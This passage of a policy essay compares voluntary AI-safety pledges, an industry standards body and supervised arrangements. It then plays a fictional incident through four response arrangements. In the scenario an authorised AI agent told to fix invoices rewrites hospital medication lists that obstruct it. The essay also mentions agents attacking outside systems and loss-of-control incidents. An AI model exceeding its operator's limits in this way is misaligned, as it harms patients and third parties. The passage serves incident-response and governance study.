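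In December, SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company pledged to form its safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

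The Standards Authority had not publicly opened by 6 December, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before the body that is supposed to certify auditors exists.

| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Brokerages, by law | Undecided | Six companies, voluntarily |
| Who writes the rules | FINRA, with SEC approval | The Authority | Each company for itself |
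| Who can overrule them | The SEC and federal courts | No public body | No public body |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not announced | None |

### What supporters expect from it

Thomas argues that competition makes developers cut corners on safety. He points out that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models because rivals were pressing ahead, and that OpenAI shortened its pre-release testing. If the law bound every frontier developer to the same rules, none would lose customers by following them. The clearinghouses solved a similar problem by requiring banks to accept loan certificates in order to take part in the daily clearing.

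This is a good argument for a body like FINRA, but it counts against the Standards Authority in its present form, because a company that finds the Authority's tests too slow can refuse to join, or can leave. Customers and insurers might eventually demand its certificate, or Congress could make membership compulsory once the rules have been shown to work, but neither is part of the announced plan.

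Supporters also stress expertise. A government agency usually cannot match the salaries of top AI engineers, which Thomas puts at roughly $1 million a year. He says Congress has never given a direct regulator the flexibility in pay, funding and procedure that industry bodies have. The Federal Reserve's board is a partial counterexample because it funds itself and sets its own salaries, though these are far below $1 million.

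Thomas would fund the AI body through a charge on companies that supply computing power, so that no single developer could threaten to withhold its money. But much of the budget would still come from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which supply computing power and also have a stake in frontier models.

### Critics who want government to set the standards

Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised letting developers police themselves. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed that the federal government hold every developer's published safety framework to minimum standards (ARI, 2026). Developers would still write the details, but a weak framework would not satisfy the law.

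The events of 2026 give these critics some support. On the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began to attack outside systems. The accord relies on an internal team and a board committee, which are of limited use if executives can ignore them. An outside auditor helps more, unless the company can restrict its review, as OpenAI did with METR's.

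Congress has not acted, but officials are already blocking releases, by criteria that ARI calls "unspecified". Supporters of self-regulation are therefore only partly right when they reply, as they often do, that the alternative is nothing. Developers face public authority in either case, and a formal supervisor would at least have to publish its rules and give reasons. Nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. No agency supervises the institute, but a separate federal commission licenses and inspects the same plants. The Standards Authority would have no such regulator working alongside it.

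### Firms outside the founding group

Aiden Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He objected to who would write the guardrails and whose interests they would protect, not to guardrails themselves. His complaint about who writes the rules is sound, because three companies are designing a body that would decide which models need evaluation, and their competitors would have to live with the result. But a testing standard is not a cartel merely because rivals wrote it.

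Thomas thinks incumbents are less likely to use rules as a barrier in AI than in finance, because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars and testing adds little to that. This is convincing for a company about to spend billions, but less so for smaller developers that build on open-weight models, who 李 reports could find it hard to take part in setting the standards. Thomas would have the public supervisor set the membership threshold, because existing members have an interest in where it falls. He suggests starting with models trained using at least 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold few models currently exceed.

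Meta's position is harder to describe as exclusion. Gold (2026) reported in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Zuckerberg had advised Trump against the body. Its first evaluations would probably not cover Meta's models, so Meta would avoid some costs but have no part in the early rules. Huang called dire predictions about AI irresponsible, and Nvidia sells chips that developers would buy more slowly if regulators slowed them down. Both men signed the accord two weeks later. They seem to have objected less to making safety promises than to a body that could enforce them, although the accord's outside auditors may prove more demanding than they expect.

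### The constitutional problem

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, American courts let Congress give a private body a role in regulation only if a public agency keeps control of the outcome. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law behind a national horse-racing authority because the Federal Trade Commission, which supervised the authority, could reject its rules but not rewrite them. Congress responded by giving the commission the power to rewrite them.

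FINRA has also faced a challenge under the doctrine. When it tried to expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage, through a fast procedure, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in November 2024 that the expulsion probably could not take effect until the SEC had reviewed it. For AI, this could mean that an industry body might order a dangerous model off the market, but an order that threatened to close the company would have to wait for the supervisor's review. The supervisor would therefore need enough staff to review an emergency order within hours, which weakens the argument that industry can supply the expertise in its place.

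Thomas proposes letting the supervisor edit the body's rules and enforce them itself, within limits set by statute. He also wants the body's board to be independent of the President, who can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. These aims conflict, because firmer control by the supervisor over the board's decisions makes the arrangement safer in court but weakens the protection from politics that the board's independence provides. Alpine also argued that FINRA's hearing officers exercise government power without a proper appointment, and opponents of an AI body could raise the same objection.

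The Standards Authority avoids the doctrine because no law would give it power over anyone, but it would still face the antitrust risks of any agreement between rivals. As an intermediate step, Thomas suggests that the President could use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust liability. CAISI would approve the agreement's testing guidelines, and the government would buy only from companies that followed them. Joining would be formally voluntary, but a developer that depends on federal contracts would be under strong pressure to do so, much as New York banks were to join the clearinghouse.

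## One AI incident under four arrangements

Nobody has seen the same AI incident handled in two different ways, so this section compares the four arrangements using a fictional incident. Its companies and figures are also invented.

Alder, Birch and Cedar develop rival AI models. Depot, a small company, runs an online database that holds medication lists for 200 hospitals. Birch and Cedar also use it to store logs of their own agents' actions. A hospital billing firm gives one of Alder's agents a valid Depot login and tells it to correct invoices. When some records get in the way of its task, the agent rewrites them, including medication lists.

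| Hour | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent starts rewriting records. |
| 3 | Pharmacists complain to Depot about wrong medication lists. Depot suspects its own software. |
| 5 | Depot traces the changes to the billing firm's login and blocks it. |
| 6 | The billing firm tells Alder, which stops the agent. Alder's logs show changes at all 200 hospitals, but Depot has found changes at only 15. |
| 18 | Alder's engineers suspect that the fault came from a training method that Birch and Cedar also use. |
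| 40 | One of Cedar's agents does similar damage at another company, unless Cedar has stopped such work. |
| 60 | Depot finishes restoring the records. |
| 72 | Hospitals finish checking on patients who may have received wrong doses. |

From hour 6, staff at each hospital consult ten altered lists an hour, or 2,000 across all 200 hospitals, until somebody warns them. Depot can warn 150 hospitals directly. The other 50 bought the service through resellers and will learn of the problem only from a public announcement. Depot could shut down the whole database, but hospitals would then lose the correct lists too. The clean-up costs Depot $8 million and the hospitals $16 million.

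Until recently it was unclear whether this would count as an incident. *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST, the US standards agency, that existing definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. In October, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits its operator set. Alder's agent meets this definition if the billing firm limited it to invoices. Responsibility is still unsettled, and *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026) lists the division of duties between developers, the firms that deploy their models, and users as a matter for future work.

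### Alder acts alone

Alder's executives decide everything. If they move as fast as OpenAI did in July, they will give Depot, the damaged company, the full list of hospitals at hour 30, about a day after the alarm, and tell the public a day later, at hour 54. By then hospital staff will have consulted 60,000 altered lists, and the damage from Cedar's agent will already have happened.

Written procedures may not speed this up. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes one AI lab where staff report incidents on an internal chat platform. The listed responses include reversing the consequences, patching, changing the training and telling the public, but not privately warning the owner of a damaged system. Some companies plan for more. Nvidia's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), says that notifying other developers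 through its security bulletin in severe cases allows a coordinated response.

Alder pays its own staff, while Depot and the hospitals pay for the clean-up unless they can recover the money later. Alder's own committee reviews the decisions, perhaps with an outside reviewer on terms that Alder sets.

A developer acting alone can respond very well. If Alder had given Depot the list and made a public announcement at hour 7, staff would have consulted 2,000 altered lists, fewer than under any of the other arrangements below. Those arrangements matter mostly when the developer hesitates.

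### Volunteers form a coalition

At hour 20 an engineer at Alder, without waiting for the company's lawyers, sends the list of hospitals to Depot and phones a former colleague at Cedar. Security researchers help, much as they did against the Conficker worm. Cedar stops its similar agents, which prevents the damage at hour 40. Birch hears the same warning, but its lawyers want proof, so it keeps its agents running. Nobody can make Birch stop them, and it is only by luck that they do no damage.

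Depot warns its 150 direct customers immediately. The volunteers don't go public, because they fear helping attackers, so the other 50 hospitals get no warning until Alder's statement at hour 54. Staff consult 45,000 altered lists, which is a modest improvement.

Each participant pays for its own time, and Depot and the hospitals are no better off than before. Anyone without a friend in the group learns of the incident late. Nobody examines the volunteers' decisions unless somebody commissions a review, as the Department of Homeland Security did after Conficker. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes current responses to AI incidents as fragmented and sometimes improvised, and recommends separate written procedures for developers, deployers and regulators. Such procedures would help this group most, since it has none.

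### A members' club responds

Suppose Alder, Birch and several other developers belong to an association with binding rules. A member whose agent damages an outside system must tell the duty officer within four hours of finding out. The others must then stop similar agents until they have tested them. Cedar, like the trust companies of 1903, thought membership cost too much and did not join.

Alder reports at hour 10, and Birch stops its agents the same day. But the club's rules keep members' reports confidential, and only its committee, which meets each morning, can release them. Depot and the public hear at hour 24, after hospital staff have consulted 36,000 altered lists. Cedar hears at the same time, but from a news item with no technical detail, so the club helps it less than one engineer's phone call did. Cedar carries on, and its agent does the damage at hour 40.

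The club's fund pays Depot's $8 million at once because Birch depends on the database. The fund then recovers the money from Alder, because if members split every bill, a careless developer would pass much of its cost to its rivals. If Alder went bankrupt, the other members would share the loss in proportion to revenue, and Birch, which has 30 percent of their combined revenue, would owe $2.4 million. The clearinghouses shared losses in much the same way.

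The hospitals are outside the club and have to pursue Alder for their $16 million. A panel of members' staff reviews the response, so Alder's competitors judge Alder. That creates a risk of the same capture problems that affected the bank clearinghouses.

Birch obeyed the rule, but another member might not. Mengesha suggests that companies post bonds, which they would forfeit if they didn't act when a trigger they had declared in advance was met. This could work better than expulsion, which would harm a developer much less than losing the daily clearing harmed a bank.

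### The club answers to a public supervisor

In this arrangement, a public supervisor approves the club's rules and can overrule its committee. The law requires large developers, including Cedar, to join. Alder's report at hour 10 also goes to the supervisor, who orders Cedar to stop its agents and has the warning published at hour 14. Staff consult 16,000 altered lists. The fund has to cover outsiders too, so it pays the hospitals before it bills Alder.

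*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) makes the closest published proposal. Developers would have to notify an agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency would coordinate containment where necessary. In the paper's example, a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails to staff at an electricity grid. The developer calls the agency six hours after discovering this, and the agency warns the grid. Twenty days after the report, the agency starts to investigate the cause, with access to the full record of the criminal's use of the model. It can then order every developer concerned to fix the same weakness.

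A slow supervisor could cancel the benefit. If it spent a day checking Alder's list before letting anyone publish a warning, the hospitals would not be warned until hour 38. By then their staff would have consulted 64,000 altered lists, more than when Alder acted alone. The supervisor should therefore be able to order a warning but not to delay one.

Even this arrangement leaves out anyone using a model that people can download and run themselves. Ortega does not settle whether his scheme would apply to such models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. If an agent built on such a model had damaged Depot, there might have been no developer able to stop it at hour 6.

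| | Alder alone | Coalition | Members' club | Supervised club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Alder's executives | Volunteers, each company for itself | Club committee | Committee, subject to the supervisor |
| Hospitals warned | 150 at hour 30, 50 at hour 54 | 150 at hour 20, 50 at hour 54 | Hour 24 | Hour 14 |
| Altered lists consulted | 60,000 | 45,000 | 36,000 | 16,000 |
| Birch told | Hour 54 | Hour 20 | Hour 10 | Hour 10 |
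| Cedar told | Hour 54 | Hour 20 | Hour 24, without detail | Hour 14 |
| Second incident | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Who pays the $24 million at first | Depot and hospitals | Depot and hospitals | Fund pays $8 million, hospitals $16 million | Fund |
| Who is left out | Rivals, Depot and hospitals, until Alder speaks | Anyone without a contact | Non-members | Users of downloadable models |
| Who reviews | Alder, or a reviewer it invites | Possibly nobody | Rival members | The supervisor, then the courts |

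The order of the columns depends on the hours assumed for each. The invented case shows where delays can arise, but not how long they would last.

### Published plans for the first hours

Xiyue (2026) sets out the most detailed plan in *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, and presents it as an early-stage proposal meant to draw criticism. In the first six hours, the developer preserves logs and records what the model did before settling on an explanation. Over the rest of the first day, an independent evaluator checks the developer's account. On the second day, experts diagnose the problem, and officials decide whether to halt the model or warn others. On the third day, the public learns whether access has stopped, who is investigating and when to expect more information.

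Most of this suits the invented case. Alder has the logs and also the strongest motive to explain them away. But if the warnings waited for the second and third days, Depot would hear at hour 24 at the earliest and the public at hour 48, and hospital staff would consult 48,000 altered lists. In Xiyue's example, a model may have produced a new way of attacking software, but the harm has not yet begun. The plan's periods overlap, so an early warning would not contradict it, but it still needs an explicit exception for harm already under way.

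Parnes (2026) criticises the federal practices on similar grounds, arguing in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that they leave victims dangerously exposed. The practices are voluntary and written mainly for organisations that train or test agents. Coordinating with affected parties is the eighth of ten. But they also include a recommendation that developers set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents, which might have saved Depot most of the three hours between the first complaints and Alder's shutdown.

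The Frontier Model Forum argues that reporting deadlines produce unreliable reports if they assume the developer has already found the cause. That is a good reason not to ask Alder for the cause at hour 10, since its engineers have no theory until hour 18 and that theory may be wrong. The objection doesn't apply to Ortega's first notice, which only has to cover what happened, what the effects were and what the developer has done about it.

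Deciding what to report is harder. Ortega would have developers write a "national security case", a structured argument that a model is safe, before releasing the model, and then report any event that weakens one of the argument's claims. He concedes that developers would then have a reason to make as few claims as possible. Alder's case might not mention medication lists. Existing law has gaps too. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from an AI policy think tank, notes that California officials said the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

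Fear of lawsuits could delay Alder as well. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, observes that a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, is as useful to a plaintiff as to someone trying to prevent the next failure. GovAI recommends testing safe harbours, which shield companies that report early. Shielding Alder from fines seems reasonable, but shielding it from the hospitals' claims would make the hospitals bear the cost of encouraging it to report.

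### How far the older cases apply

**The developer may have caused the crisis.** The New York Clearing House could force out the speculators whose failure had set off the runs, but nobody can remove Alder from the response, because only Alder can read its logs and retrain its model. This weakens the comparison with banking a good deal. Software makers are a closer match, since they also have to repair flaws they created. CERT/CC set a date for publishing each flaw, 45 days out, and the maker could not veto it. A similar rule for Alder would have to set the deadline in hours.

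**Developers pool skill and access instead of cash.** Any bank could use borrowed cash, but Birch's engineers could do little with Alder's model unless Alder showed them its secrets. Skilled people are also scarce, and those who help Alder are not checking Birch. Sharing warnings is easier than lending, because Alder still has its warning after giving it to Cedar, while a bank that lends cash no longer has it for its own depositors. A club for sharing warnings should therefore need less sacrifice from its members than a clearinghouse did, though warnings can embarrass the sender in a way that loans did not.

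Members of a clearinghouse knew roughly how much they could lose because loan certificates were capped, but nobody can cap the damage an AI agent causes. A fund that can handle a $24 million loss could be useless against one a hundred times larger.

**The banks' reason for secrecy applies only partly here.** Hiding the weakest banks' figures may have helped depositors, because a run could ruin even a sound bank. Hospital staff who learn that a medication list is wrong do not make it worse, because they simply stop using it. That reason therefore doesn't justify hiding the damage or the names of those affected. It does justify withholding details that would let someone else provoke the same fault, and Xiyue would give those only to people who need them for the repair. Slightly like a bank run, 200 hospitals leaving Depot in the same hour might disrupt care more than the faulty lists, which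 is a reason to send instructions with the warning.

In 1907 no public body could lend to the trust companies, but Alder could phone several agencies. Hoefer reports that a White House task force told developers in October that they must disclose incidents immediately, then began designing a disclosure process. This weakens the claim that no public body can act in time, though how much depends on how quickly agencies respond. Response times vary widely in Ortega's examples. American aviation officials closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center, while Pennsylvania's governor announced a partial evacuation around Three Mile Island about 56 hours after the accident. A response as slow as Pennsylvania's would come far too late for the hospitals.

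Agencies also need to know when to act. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) concludes that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of the most powerful AI in time. That conclusion is informed judgement based on interviews and five tabletop exercises, not a record of governments failing. The case for private response is probably weaker in AI than it was in 1907, but it still exists.

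**The harm may be irreversible.** Most depositors who could not withdraw cash in 1907 got it a few weeks later, but a patient who takes the wrong dose may not recover. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates incidents where people could regain control of a system at extreme cost from those where they could not regain it at all. It reserves emergency response for the first kind and recommends building resilience beforehand for the second. Under any of the four arrangements, a club or supervisor that begins work at hour 10 is useful only in the first kind.

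Irreversibility also changes how much proof should be needed before stopping an agent. Suppose a three-day pause costs Cedar $1 million and would prevent a second incident costing $24 million. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of that incident is above about 4 percent, and this threshold would be lower if the estimate included injuries to patients. But other people bear most of the damage. If Cedar expects to pay only $5 million in compensation, it gains from pausing only when the chance is above 20 percent. Between 4 and 20 percent, Cedar has a financial reason to keep the agent running, and only an arrangement that can compel it to pause or compensate it for pausing removes that reason.
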